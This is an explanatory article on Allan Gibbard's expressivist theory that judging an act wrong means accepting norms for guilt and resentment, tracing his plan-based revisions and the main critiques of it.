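# Moral judgment as accepting norms for guilt and resentment

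## The background: moral judgments as expressions of attitude

Allan Gibbard (born 1942) is an American philosopher who taught for most of his career at the University of Michigan. Much of his work is in metaethics, the part of ethical theory that deals with what moral words mean and what people are doing when they make moral judgments. He first answered these questions fully in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), where he argued that a moral judgment is about when certain feelings, chiefly guilt and resentment, make sense.

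Take a plain case. A man promises to drive a friend to hospital for an appointment. On the day, he stays at home to watch a match. He has not forgotten, the car is in order, and nobody in the house needs him. A neighbour hears about it and says, "That was wrong." According to Gibbard, the neighbour is not describing a feature of the man's conduct, as she might describe his car as blue. She is voicing her acceptance of certain norms, where a norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an act, a belief or a feeling in given circumstances. Her norms here are for feelings. Under them guilt is apt for the man, meaning that it makes sense for him to feel it, and resentment is apt for the friend and for other people who learn what he did. (Gibbard's full definition also makes room for excuses.)

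### Expressivism

Expressivism is the general view that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes speakers express with them, not from facts the sentences describe. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting that one has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) gives an example. Someone who says "the sun is shining" expresses a belief about the weather, while someone who says "I believe that the sun is shining" reports that belief and is talking about herself. If a bright lamp outside the window has fooled her, the report is true but the remark about the weather is false. An expressivist holds that "that was wrong" expresses the neighbour's attitude without reporting it, just as "the sun is shining" does with the belief.

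This matters when people disagree. Suppose "that was wrong" simply meant "I disapprove of that", and the man's brother answers the neighbour, "No, it wasn't." She has reported that she disapproves, and he has reported that he does not. Both reports can be true, so they have not contradicted each other, which is hard to believe. The expressivist locates the conflict in the attitudes themselves. The neighbour is against what the man did, the brother is not, and nobody can consistently hold both positions.

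The attitudes are non-cognitive, which means roughly that they are states such as wanting, planning or disapproving rather than beliefs about how things are. The usual illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should leave his list as it is and go back to the shop. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's, and philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The philosopher Michael Smith explains it by what the two states tend to do. When a car will not start, its owner's belief that it works tends to disappear, but the desire for a working car tends to stay and lead the owner to ring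 a mechanic.

The standard argument for placing moral judgments on the shopper's side has two premises. The first is that a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it, even if laziness or fear stops her. If the man had said on the morning of the appointment that he really ought to go, but had felt no inclination at all to go, we might well doubt that he meant it. The second premise is that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone. So a moral judgment must consist, at least in part, of something other than belief.

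Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, rejects the first premise. He argues that he can believe morality requires him to report his betting income to the tax authorities, feel sure that nobody will catch him, and have no motivation to report it. He also complains that Gibbard overlooked mixed theories, on which a speaker both expresses a special state of mind and states a fact. Gibbard had argued that anyone who hears "rational" as a mere description misses the endorsement in it, but Sinnott-Armstrong points out that this counts only against purely descriptive theories. The complaint seems fair, but it doesn't refute the positive half of Gibbard's view, that someone who makes a normative judgment expresses a particular kind of state of mind.

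An older difficulty concerns logic. Suppose the brother had urged the man to stay at home, and someone argues as follows: it was wrong to stay; if it was wrong to stay, it was wrong to urge him to stay; therefore it was wrong to urge him to stay. The argument is valid. But a person can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of anybody, so the meaning of "wrong" there cannot lie in the speaker's expressed disapproval. And if the word changes its meaning between the premises, the argument is not valid.

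Gibbard replies by treating a normative belief as ruling out certain combinations of a complete system of norms with a complete set of facts. Someone who accepts the first premise rules out all combinations on which staying was not wrong. Someone who accepts the second rules out those on which staying was wrong and the urging was not. Together the premises rule out every combination on which the urging was not wrong, which is just what the conclusion requires. Sinnott-Armstrong grants that the method works within its limits. He adds that one could treat claims about causes in the same way and still think that causes are real, so the method by itself does not make a theory expressivist. The theory in the 1990 book was expressivist because it also claimed that normative judgments are neither true nor false and that accepting a norm involves motivation.

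Gibbard has since given up the first of these. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), written for a collection of essays on his work, he holds that to call something true is chiefly to agree with it, and he counts many normative claims as true. He is still an expressivist because he explains normative thinking without supposing that it represents a further part of reality. The view also does not make morality a matter of private opinion. The neighbour can oppose breaking such promises whatever the promise-breaker thinks, and can regard a future change in her own opinion as a change for the worse.

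### From having a feeling to endorsing it

Expressivism began with simpler theories called emotivism. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a person who calls an act wrong adds nothing factual to the description of the act, and only expresses a special ethical feeling about it. The American Charles Stevenson, writing in 1937 and 1944, paid more attention to argument between people. He held that a speaker uses moral words to influence the attitudes of others as well as to express his own, and that two people may agree on every fact and still disagree in attitude. Gibbard's connection to Stevenson is partly institutional, since he regularly taught the metaethics course that Stevenson had started at Michigan.

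It is implausible, however, that a moral judgment is a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people's many moral thoughts do not seem to share any one way of feeling. Feeling and judgment can also occur separately. If the man had set out in good time and his car had broken down on the way, he might have felt guilty about his friend for days while correctly believing that he had done nothing wrong. In the original example, he may admit that he behaved badly and feel only pleasure at the result of the match.

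Gibbard's own example is from the 1960s, when young men began to wear their hair long. He felt disapproval, but when he asked himself whether anything was really wrong with long hair on men, he answered no. If judging something wrong were the same as feeling disapproval of it, he would have judged long hair to be both wrong and not wrong. Instead, as people sometimes do, he considered whether his feeling made sense and decided that it did not.

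Gibbard therefore identifies the judgment with endorsing the feeling rather than having it. To think the man's conduct wrong is to think that guilt and resentment over it make sense, and to think that a feeling makes sense is to accept norms that permit it. The neighbour can judge the conduct wrong without being angry as she speaks, just as someone can call a film frightening without trembling. The account is still expressivist because, in Gibbard's view, accepting a norm is itself a non-cognitive state that tends to guide what one does and feels.

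Expressivists disagree about what it is to endorse a reaction. Blackburn (2022), in *Assessing Feelings*, thinks that the gap between a reaction and a verdict is very common and not specific to morality. A mother who enjoys a play her daughter acted in may suspect that it was dull. A jaded wine expert gets no pleasure from a wine that he can tell may be excellent. Blackburn would explain such cases with ordinary attitudes only. We are more or less comfortable with our own reactions, largely because we imagine how they would look to other people, and more or less ready to stand by them in public. Gibbard replies that a person may be uncomfortable with a feeling for many reasons, for example because it will offend his friends. The discomfort that matters is the thought that the feeling is unwarranted, which is what needs explaining. Gibbard instead supposes that accepting a norm is a distinct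 psychological state, though he admits that standard psychology contains no such state and that the hypothesis may fail. On both accounts, the feeling and the judgment can each occur without the other.

### Guilt, resentment and blame

In everyday terms, guilt is the painful feeling the man may have about what he did, usually along with a wish to make up for it. Resentment is his friend's anger at him for how he treated her, which differs from annoyance at how things turned out. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives the example of a strap that breaks on an old, reliable bag. The owner may be disappointed, but she does not feel betrayed, as she might if she believed somebody had broken it on purpose with her in mind. A breakdown on the road would likewise have left the friend frustrated, not resentful. She resents the man because he was free to come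 and preferred the match.

Hieronymi is explaining the ideas of the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who named such feelings "reactive attitudes" in his essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson started from how much people care about others' attitudes and intentions towards them. We demand some degree of goodwill from those we deal with, and we react when we do not get it. The Open University, in its teaching material on the essay, distinguishes three kinds of reaction: resentment at what someone has done to oneself, indignation on behalf of others, and attitudes to one's own conduct, such as guilt, remorse and the sense of being under an obligation. The broken promise can provoke all three, since the friend resents it, the neighbour is indignant, and the man feels guilty.

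Gibbard's original formula mentions only guilt and resentment, so "resentment" has to cover the neighbour's anger as well as the friend's. Darwall, in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts* (2022), thinks this stretches the word. In his view, resentment is appropriate only for victims and those who identify with them, so he adds "or blame" to the formula, because anyone may blame, including the wrongdoer. Howard Nye, in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (2022), expects the strongest initial opposition from philosophers who think that guilt already contains a judgment of moral blame and so could hardly help to explain such a judgment.

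The link between wrongness and such feelings is older than expressivism. John Stuart Mill made it in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, by the opinion of other people or, failing both, by "the reproaches of his own conscience". The law would not punish a missed lift to hospital, so in this example the punishment would have to come from opinion and conscience. Because Mill says only that the person ought to be punished, an act can still be wrong when the wrongdoer's conscience is too hardened to reproach him. Gibbard recalls that when he wrote the 1990 book he thought he was taking his account of wrongness from Mill and from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. He dropped legal punishment, kept the feelings, and added a theory of what it is to think that someone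 ought to have them.

All this concerns morality in what Gibbard calls the narrow sense. In his wide sense, morality is the whole question of what it makes sense to do. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, drew much the same distinction between how one should live and what one's duty is. Plenty of conduct can be criticised only in the wide sense. If the man had promised nothing and had stayed up until three watching matches before a day's work, the neighbour could call him foolish, but neither guilt nor resentment would be warranted.

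The narrow sense also leaves out some of what people admire. Darwall imagines two people discussing an act that would do others a great deal of good but require a very large sacrifice from the agent. They agree that it would be the morally best thing to do. One thinks that morality requires it, and the other thinks that the sacrifice makes it permissible to refuse. They understand each other, so "morally best" and "morally required" must be different ideas. For Darwall, as for Gibbard, the two speakers disagree about whether a person who refused without excuse would be to blame. Gibbard's definition uses "wrong" in the narrow sense, which is tied to blame.

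The neighbour can accept norms for guilt and resentment without feeling either as she speaks. But she has felt both on other occasions, and would probably feel guilty if she had left a friend waiting herself. A different judge might never feel either. It could be an unusual human being, or a language model that produces moral verdicts in fluent English. Could such a judge accept the norms that the neighbour accepts, or only norms for when guilt and resentment are apt for human beings, which don't apply to any feeling of its own? If only the latter, would it mean what the neighbour means by "that was wrong"?

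## How Gibbard defines "wrong"

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard first explains "rational", then uses it to explain when a person is to blame, and then uses blame to explain "wrong". On this account, someone who could not accept norms for guilt and resentment could not judge anything wrong.

### Rational, blameworthy, wrong

For Gibbard, to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. He applies the word to acts, beliefs and feelings, and "makes sense" or "warranted" would often do as well. *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* gives the example of someone telling a friend that she ought to watch the programmes she enjoys rather than ones that bore her. The speaker is pointing out which choice makes sense, without implying a moral duty. Gibbard calls this kind of endorsement "flavorless". Words for morality, aesthetics and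 good manners have a flavour, and he explains them using the flavorless word "rational".

Sinnott-Armstrong objects that the formula is too broad. A woman who remarks that it is not impolite to smoke when you are alone expresses her acceptance of norms that permit smoking alone. But these are norms of politeness, and she may still think smoking is irrational. Gibbard can't reply that he meant norms of rationality, since "rational" is the word he is explaining. He also can't reply that he meant all of a person's norms taken together. A thief may accept norms of rationality that permit him to steal a car and moral norms that forbid it. His norms as a whole forbid the theft, yet he still thinks it is rational.

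This seems right about the formula as it stands. Gibbard (2009) gives something like an answer in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*. Following the British philosopher A. C. Ewing, he treats warrant as the basic normative concept and uses it to define others. For instance, an act is admirable if admiring it is warranted. Instead of defining warrant itself, he describes the state of mind of someone who thinks a thing warranted. So the norms behind "rational" must differ from the norms of politeness in how people accept them and what that acceptance does, which a one-line formula cannot show.

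Sinnott-Armstrong also notices that Gibbard sometimes uses "rational" for what norms permit and sometimes for what they recommend. The difference matters for feelings, because a promise-breaker who enjoys the match without feeling guilty has made a mistake about how to feel only if the neighbour's norms require guilt rather than merely permit it. She presumably means that guilt is required. In his *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard speaks of a "must" of fittingness, by which a person must have a feeling when it would be unfitting not to have it.

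Someone who judges an act wrong also means her norm to apply to other people, unlike a rule she might adopt only for herself, such as never drinking alcohol. In 1990 Gibbard explained the difference by saying that she also accepts a higher-order norm requiring people to accept the first one, whereas she thinks they are free to reject her rule about alcohol. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that she might regard the higher-order norm as optional too, and every norm above it, so the analysis never ends. It may not need to end, because hardly anyone has opinions about fourth-order norms, and the ordinary claim to speak for more than oneself may be just as indefinite at that level.

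Gibbard uses his account of "rational" to define blame. The man is to blame if it would be rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him. "Rational" here means warranted rather than useful. If resentment would only raise the friend's blood pressure before the appointment, the friend has a reason to calm down, but this does not show that the man is innocent.

*Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, by Björnsson and McPherson, notes that for Gibbard, moral judgments about resentment concern what to feel from a standpoint of full but impartial engagement. Someone who takes up this standpoint cares about both the friend left waiting and the man who wanted to see the match, and favours neither. By contrast, the friend's mother might be furious out of all proportion, the brother might take the man's side whatever he did, and a stranger who read about the episode in another country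 would probably feel nothing.

Gibbard needs the observer to be both engaged and impartial. A wholly detached observer might resent nothing, and then nothing would count as wrong. An engaged but partial observer would resent whatever hurt her own side. To call an act wrong, the neighbour only has to accept norms for what to feel when engaged and impartial. She does not have to reach that state herself before she speaks.

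On page 45 of the 1990 book, Gibbard defines an act as wrong if and only if it violates standards for ruling out actions, and an agent in a normal frame of mind who violated those standards "because he was not substantially motivated to conform to them" would be to blame.

The standards are rules such as "Don't break a promise to a friend merely for your own amusement." Gibbard doesn't list them but identifies them by the blame that would follow from a certain kind of violation, so a utilitarian and a Kantian can use "wrong" in the same sense while disagreeing about which acts are wrong.

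The original example meets every condition. The man violates the standard, his state of mind is normal, and he stays at home because he cares too little about keeping his word. So he is to blame, and his act is wrong.

The man might instead have an excuse. On the morning of the appointment, a new medicine leaves him listless and muddled, an effect nobody had warned him about. He remembers the promise but feels no motivation to keep it, and he sits down to watch the match. He has violated the same standard, again because he lacked motivation. But his frame of mind is not normal, and it would make little sense for him to feel guilty or for his friend to resent him once they both know about the medicine, so he is not to blame. His act was still wrong by Gibbard's definition, because somebody in a normal frame of mind who broke the promise out of indifference would be to blame. "Normal frame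 of mind" thus stands for the conditions under which we hold people responsible. Sinnott-Armstrong paraphrases the definition in this way: an act is wrong when the agent would be to blame if he were responsible.

The requirement about motivation excludes a different sort of case. Suppose the hospital had told the man the wrong day. He would have failed to turn up because he was misinformed, not because he was indifferent, so the test for blame would not apply to him as it does to the man who preferred the match.

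In the *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard raises the worry that nobody can say what counts as an excuse without already knowing what is wrong, but he thinks one can probably explain excuses independently. He also has to explain guilt without mentioning wrongness, or his definition would be circular.

To think an act wrong is to accept norms that would, prima facie, sanction guilt and resentment if someone performed it. "Prima facie" allows for excuses like the medicine.

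### Doing wrong and being irrational

Norms for acts differ from norms for feelings, so a person can ask whether it is ever rational to do wrong. On the morning of the appointment, the man might admit that he would deserve to feel guilty and that his friend would be entitled to resent him, but still wonder whether the match was worth it. If "wrong" simply meant "irrational", he would be asking whether it is rational to act irrationally.

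Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the separation goes too far. On Gibbard's analysis, someone can consistently hold that it is rational to steal a car and rational to feel guilty afterwards. Guilt then looks like a parking fee, which anyone may pay in order to park. But a person who really believes that stealing is wrong does not believe that she may steal as long as she feels guilty afterwards. The objection has force because the 1990 definition does not make an act's wrongness count against doing it.

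Gibbard has since moved a long way towards his critics. He now accepts, with Darwall and Nye, that an act is not wrong if the agent had sufficient reason to do it. Darwall argues that nobody can coherently blame a person while granting that he had sufficient reason to act as he did. If the neighbour became convinced that the man had been right, all things considered, to stay at home, she would have to withdraw her accusation. Gibbard therefore no longer holds that an act can be both wrong and rational, which Sinnott-Armstrong found objectionable. An act can still be irrational without being wrong, such as staying up until three before a day's work.

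Defining "wrong" in terms of guilt and resentment also separates moral objections from mere preferences. Björnsson and McPherson point out that someone may want you not to do something, yet insist that he would not hold it against you if you did. He does not seem to think the act would be morally wrong, and a theory that identified moral judgment with being against an act would have trouble explaining why not.

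Gibbard's definition also lets us say what a general sceptic about morality rejects. A woman might think that guilt and resentment never make sense. She could still keep her promises because she is fond of her friends, agree that the man caused needless distress, and even wish he had gone. By Gibbard's definition, she thinks that nothing is morally wrong. Her position is consistent, but it would be contradictory if "wrong" meant "causing needless distress". She and the neighbour understand each other and disagree about how to feel.

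A sceptic of this kind might still feel intense guilt but regard it as senseless, much as Gibbard regarded his own disapproval of long hair. A person who never felt guilty could also think, without contradiction, that he ought to.

### "Wrong" inside longer sentences

People say "that was wrong", but they also say that it was wrong if he promised, or wonder whether it was wrong. Gibbard handles such sentences with pairs, each made up of a possible world (a complete way things might be) and a system of norms. The promise can serve as a very small example.

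Suppose the neighbour knows that the man stayed at home to watch the match and was in a normal frame of mind, but not whether he had promised his friend a lift. That leaves two possibilities about the facts. We can also consider two possible norms. Under one, guilt is apt only for idle promise-breaking, and under the other, it is never apt. Under both, resentment is apt exactly when guilt is. Combining each possibility about the facts with each norm gives four pairs.

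| Did he promise? | Norm for guilt | Was staying home wrong? | Which sentence rules the pair out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Apt for idle promise-breaking | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | Never apt | No | "If he promised, staying home was wrong" |
| No | Apt for idle promise-breaking | No | "He promised" |
| No | Never apt | No | "He promised" |

If the neighbour accepts "if he promised, staying home was wrong", she rules out only the pair in which he promised and guilt is never apt. Staying home was not wrong in two of the three remaining pairs, so she has not yet condemned anyone. When she learns that he did promise, she also rules out the two pairs without a promise. In the only pair left, staying home was wrong, so she must accept that it was. "Wrong" means the same thing throughout, because the third column is the same whichever sentence she is considering.

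Nobody has a complete system of norms, one that would cover every situation and rank norms that conflict. The neighbour can still rule out some pairs and leave the rest open, just as people can have beliefs about the weather without a complete theory of the world.

A sceptic who is sure that there was no promise has ruled out both pairs in which he promised, so she counts as accepting "if he promised, staying home was wrong". This is odd, because most people would say she rejects it. But the same familiar problem arises for "if" sentences without moral words. Gibbard thinks that plain "if" sentences express high confidence in one thing given another, and on that reading only the pairs with a promise matter.

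The American philosopher Jamie Dreier raised a deeper objection. He invented the word "hiyo" and stipulated that "Bob is hiyo" is a way of calling out to Bob, with no further meaning. Nobody knows what "if the bus is late, Bob is hiyo" would mean. Yet we could copy Gibbard's method, pair each possible world with a complete list of people to call out to, and say that the sentence rules out every pair in which the bus is late and Bob is not on the list. We could even show that arguments containing "hiyo" are valid. We still wouldn't understand the sentence, so a table of pairs does not by itself give words a meaning.

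The natural reply is that calling out to someone is a deed, whereas accepting a norm is a state of mind that people can be in conditionally. Before the neighbour knows about the promise, she can already be disposed to think guilt apt if he made one. This is plausible, but it means that the explanation comes from the psychology of accepting norms, and the pairs only represent that psychology.

Sinnott-Armstrong reaches much the same conclusion by asking what is wrong with inconsistency. Someone who accepts both premises about the promise and denies the conclusion has ruled out every pair. A realist can object that her three opinions cannot all be true. In 1990 Gibbard denied that normative judgments were true or false, so he gave a practical objection instead, that others will stop taking a person who contradicts herself seriously and she will lose the benefits of discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong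 observes that this often doesn't happen. The audience may not notice the contradiction, people go on talking to a boss or a friend whose views are inconsistent, and in politics inconsistent moral views sometimes seem necessary for success. Something is still wrong with the views in all these cases, and Gibbard's practical objection does not explain what it is.

### The restatement in terms of plans

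In his second book on the subject, *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard now explains normative judgment through decisions and plans, which makes better answers possible. To conclude that something is "the thing to do" is to decide to do it, or to plan to do it if the situation arises. He stipulates this meaning, then argues that ordinary judgments about what one ought to do are judgments about the thing to do.

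Plans can be for feelings and beliefs as well as acts. Gibbard gives the example of saying that we ought to believe in natural selection, given our evidence, but that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had no such warrant. This roughly expresses a plan to believe in it with our evidence and not with his. Similarly, the neighbour's moral judgment becomes a pair of plans. She plans to resent the man for staying at home, and to feel guilty about it if she were him. The standpoint for the resentment is still impartial engagement. Björnsson and McPherson summarise the view this way, leaving excuses aside for simplicity. Gibbard regards the later account as a development of the earlier one.

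Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, explain why plans suit Gibbard's purpose. There is nothing wrong with a man having mixed feelings about courting a woman, but if he plans both to court her and not to, he has made a mistake whether or not anybody notices. Because planning itself requires consistency, Gibbard no longer has to rely on the reactions of an audience. In his formal apparatus, complete plans for every possible situation, which he calls hyperplans, replace complete systems of norms. The neighbour's partial plans correspond to all the hyperplans she could adopt without changing her mind.

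Hyperplans help with another of Sinnott-Armstrong's complaints. Most people think that two acts cannot differ in wrongness unless they differ in some ordinary factual respect. If two men broke exactly similar promises and circumstances were exactly similar too, it would be absurd to condemn only one of them. Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out that Gibbard gave no reason for this in 1990. Gibbard gives one in his 2003 book. A plan must identify the situations it is for by features the planner could recognise, so nobody can plan to treat two situations differently if they have no discernible difference.

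Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains why Gibbard needs plans for being another person. Suppose the neighbour plans to feel guilty if she is ever in the man's position, and the brother plans to feel no guilt if he is. If each is planning only for their own case, the plans are compatible, and the two could agree about everything. Gibbard therefore makes the agent's identity part of the situation. Each plans for being that very man, with his character, his history and his friend, so their plans conflict.

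Gibbard admits that this is not planning in the full, literal sense, but says we think as if we could plan for other people's predicaments. In the 2009 paper he describes this as planning for being someone else "forthwith". The neighbour imagines that she is about to become the man, with all his properties, and decides beforehand, in her own words, what to feel when she does. She plans for the man's guilt, but the resentment in the other half of her judgment is her own.

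A planner of this kind also has to decide whose judgment to trust. Gibbard considers Socrates in prison, choosing between escape and the hemlock. Suppose his wife Xanthippe plans what to do if she were Socrates. She may think that Socrates should plan by his own best judgment, which favours the hemlock, but judge for herself that the thing to do in his place is to escape. She would then conclude that he planned well but acted badly, and not because he was ignorant of the facts. Gibbard allows such innocent mistakes. Daskal argues that Xanthippe should not reach this conclusion, because any reason she has to defer to Socrates about how to plan is equally a reason to defer to him about what to do.

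The Schroeters raise a simpler objection, based on weakness of will. People often judge that an act is the right thing to do and still do not plan to do it. A man who says "I know I ought to go" and then sits down to watch the match seems to be an example. If so, the judgment cannot be the same thing as the plan. The objection applies less directly to "wrong", because the plans there are for feelings, and the man can stay at home while planning to feel guilty about it. But it still applies if he judges his conduct wrong and does not plan to feel guilty.

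Negation causes a more technical problem. Suppose one person thinks a man ought to go, another thinks it is not the case that he ought to go, and a third has no opinion. The first plans to go, for the case of being him. The second can't be planning not to go, because that would mean thinking he ought *not* to go, which is too strong. Nor can she merely lack a plan, because then she would be no different from the third. *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* credits Dreier and others with this point, and argues that "wrong" largely avoids the problem because its definition has an extra layer. A person can plan to resent the man for going, which corresponds to thinking it was wrong to go; plan not to resent him for staying, which corresponds to thinking it was not wrong to stay; or have no plan about resentment, which corresponds to having no opinion. Some of the problem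 remains, because planning not to resent is still different from thinking resentment optional.

Gibbard's latest treatment deals with this by dropping the word "plan", which he kept having to qualify. A plan may include an arbitrary choice between two equally good routes to the hospital, for example, which corresponds to no judgment about what one ought to do. He now speaks of what a person requires, permits or forbids herself to do, for the case of being in someone's exact situation. To think that the man need not go is to permit oneself not to go if in his situation, which differs both from forbidding oneself to go and from having no view. Mark Schroeder, the philosopher named in the paper's title, thinks expressivists should explain logical conflict by a single attitude with inconsistent contents, so he would ask why permitting one thing conflicts with requiring its opposite. Gibbard can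 reply that the two states have different roles in leading up to action, since requiring leaves a person one option and permitting leaves the alternative open.

He has made a larger change to the definition of "wrong". Nye persuaded him that guilt and resentment concern past acts, whereas a person deciding what to do needs an idea of wrongness that applies to acts not yet done. In the *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard therefore adopts Nye's proposal that right and wrong concern when to feel obligated. Gibbard says that cutting an article out of a library journal is wrong in that one must feel obligated not to do it, at least if one might otherwise do it.

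This usually makes no difference, since one should normally feel guilty after doing what one should feel obligated to avoid. Gibbard mentions a possible exception. If the only way to save a group of people were to sacrifice one's own daughter, he thinks a parent perhaps ought to feel obligated to do it, yet ought not to feel guilty for saving her instead. He admits he is puzzled about why. The new definition still involves guilt, because Nye connects feeling obligated with a guilt-tinged aversion to the alternatives, but resentment no longer appears in it.

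Not everyone has followed him. Darwall still builds his account on blame, and Mason (2023), in a doctoral thesis, defends an analysis of moral wrongness in terms of blameworthiness.

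## What it is to accept a norm

Gibbard's definition of "wrong" relies on the idea of accepting a norm, which he explains in chapter 4 of *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. He treats acceptance as a psychological state that we can identify by its effects. But norms also influence people who do not accept them, so he has to distinguish accepting a norm from merely being influenced by it.

### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

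In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and tested a "learner", who sat strapped to a chair in another room, on a list of word pairs. For every mistake the teacher had to give an electric shock, stronger each time. The shocks were fake, but the teachers did not know that, and each had felt a sample shock of 45 volts. If a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him that he must go on and assured him that the learner was coming to no real harm. In two versions with forty volunteers each, 65 and 62.5 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

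A week before the experiment, most of the volunteers would surely have denied that it makes sense to torture a stranger because an experimenter insists on it. Gibbard thinks they still denied it in the laboratory. In his view, a typical volunteer accepts a norm against inflicting such pain, and accepts that it outweighs any duty to help with an experiment. But he is in the grip of a norm of cooperation, which requires him to do his part and not defy the person in charge, and which moves him even though he thinks it should not.

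This differs from ordinary temptation. A person who keeps eating peanuts after deciding to stop is giving in to an appetite, but the volunteer has no appetite for hurting people. He is following a social rule that he usually has good reason to follow, and that he may even accept for ordinary occasions. He is in its grip because it still controls what he does when, by his own standards, he should set it aside.

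The experiments do not prove that Gibbard's description is right. Some volunteers may have believed the experimenter's assurances, or thought that science justified the pain, and so accepted a norm that permitted them to continue. Gibbard only needs his description to be true of some of the volunteers.

A norm can grip someone who could not put it into words. For example, two acquaintances talking at a party keep a certain distance apart, and one steps back if the other comes too close, though neither could say what the distance is. In a talk summary in The Descent of Moral Sentiment's *Abstracts* (2016), Jonathan Birch notes that Gibbard thought acceptance was uniquely human and dependent on language, but that norms could grip dogs as well as people. Birch suggests that "grip" covers a range from bare tendencies to act in a certain way to much more sophisticated guidance that the agent is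 unaware of.

### The tendencies that make up acceptance

Gibbard connects accepting a norm with what he calls normative discussion, in which people work out together what to do, think or feel in a situation they are not in at the time. The neighbour, the brother and the friend's mother might have such a discussion about the broken promise a week after the match.

If the neighbour accepts her norm, she tends to avow it in the discussion, that is, to put it forward as her own view. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that Gibbard means unconstrained discussion, in which speakers have relaxed their self-censorship, so what she would say to please her employer doesn't count. She also tends to respond to demands for consistency. If the brother reminds her that she once let a friend down to go to a concert, she will look for a difference between the cases, admit that she behaved badly too, or change her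 norm. And she tends to be influenced by what the others avow. If they all think that a promise matters less when the friend could easily have taken a taxi, she will probably move some way towards them, and they may move towards her.

The remaining tendency, which Gibbard calls normative governance, is for the conclusions people reach in discussion to influence what they do, think and feel when they later meet a similar situation. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of someone who concludes in discussion that one ought to contribute to famine relief, and therefore contributes when the next famine occurs. He contrasts her with someone who smokes for pleasure, which is not normative governance because her motive does not come from discussion.

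Gibbard defines accepting a norm as "whatever psychic state, if any, gives rise to this syndrome of avowal and governance". So acceptance is the cause of the tendencies to avow the norm and be governed by it, rather than the tendencies themselves. By adding "if any", Gibbard allows that no single state may be responsible.

Gibbard's reason for expecting such a state is evolutionary. Early humans hunted, shared food and quarrelled with the same few companions, and each often did best when they all coordinated. Two hunters who both expect the larger share of a kill may fight over it, and each would usually do better with any division they both expected. Other animals can coordinate only over what is in front of them, but people with language could discuss last month's quarrel or next month's hunt and agree in advance. Agreement would have been rare if people never moved towards one another's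 opinions or had to stand by what they had said, and useless if it didn't affect what they did later. Gibbard suggests that natural selection therefore favoured all three tendencies together.

In his Berkeley lectures, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) extends the story to emotions. Emotions affect reproduction through the actions they prompt. Resentment, for example, tends to prompt punishment, and in some social circumstances a person who cannot control it will damage his own prospects. Gibbard suggests, in what he calls speculation, that humans therefore evolved the capacity to control their feelings through talk and through thoughts in words.

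Some of Gibbard's account agrees with current psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* says that people often become motivated both to comply with the norms they adopt and to enforce them on others. But children might acquire these motives through imitation and punishment, without any discussion, in which case being in the grip of norms would be enough to explain them. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* is more helpful to Gibbard. It argues that if normative judgments evolved because they made planning and cooperation more efficient, they probably influence motivation directly, since a direct mechanism would be more reliable. This supports the idea of governance, but a judgment that influences motivation directly might still be a belief.

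Most of these tendencies do not require any particular emotion. The neighbour can avow her norm calmly, and she is sincere if she would say the same with no reason to pretend. Embarrassment may make people quicker to resolve an inconsistency, but someone who disliked having inconsistent opinions would resolve it too. People probably influence one another partly through affection, admiration and the fear of being left out, but none of these feelings is guilt or resentment, and a person who merely respected other people's good sense might change her mind just as readily.

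Governance is different, because what a norm governs depends on what it is a norm for. A norm for acts governs acts, so if the neighbour accepts that one should keep promises to friends, she will tend to keep hers, whatever she feels about it. Likewise, norms for guilt and resentment, which Gibbard uses to define "wrong", should govern those feelings. A woman who kept every promise and argued tirelessly that others should do so would show that a norm for acts governed her, but not that she accepted any norm for guilt. If she never felt guilt, there would be no guilt for such a norm to govern.

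### How a norm can govern a feeling

Gibbard admits that it sounds artificial to speak of plans for feelings, because we carry out ordinary plans by choice, and we can't choose to feel guilty the way we choose to stand up. But he points out that feelings respond somewhat to our judgments about whether they are warranted. In his example, he had hoped for a piece of cake and feels a flash of resentment when somebody else takes it. His resentment may subside when he reflects that the other person had as much right to the cake as he did. If it doesn't, and he complains, the others present may correct him.

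A judgment can also strengthen a feeling or cause one. The man who stayed at home might at first feel only pleasure at the result. Later he learns that his friend waited on the doorstep for forty minutes and missed the appointment. He thinks he had no excuse and ought to feel terrible, and he begins to.

People sometimes fail to feel as they think they should. In *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, a dissertation that Gibbard co-supervised, Nye (2009) calls what they then experience "recalcitrance dissonance". The person feels weak, or inadequate to the demands of reason, rather than in two minds. Nye adds that this normally happens only when someone thinks a feeling is required. If the neighbour thought resentment was merely permissible, she could remain calm without feeling that she had failed.

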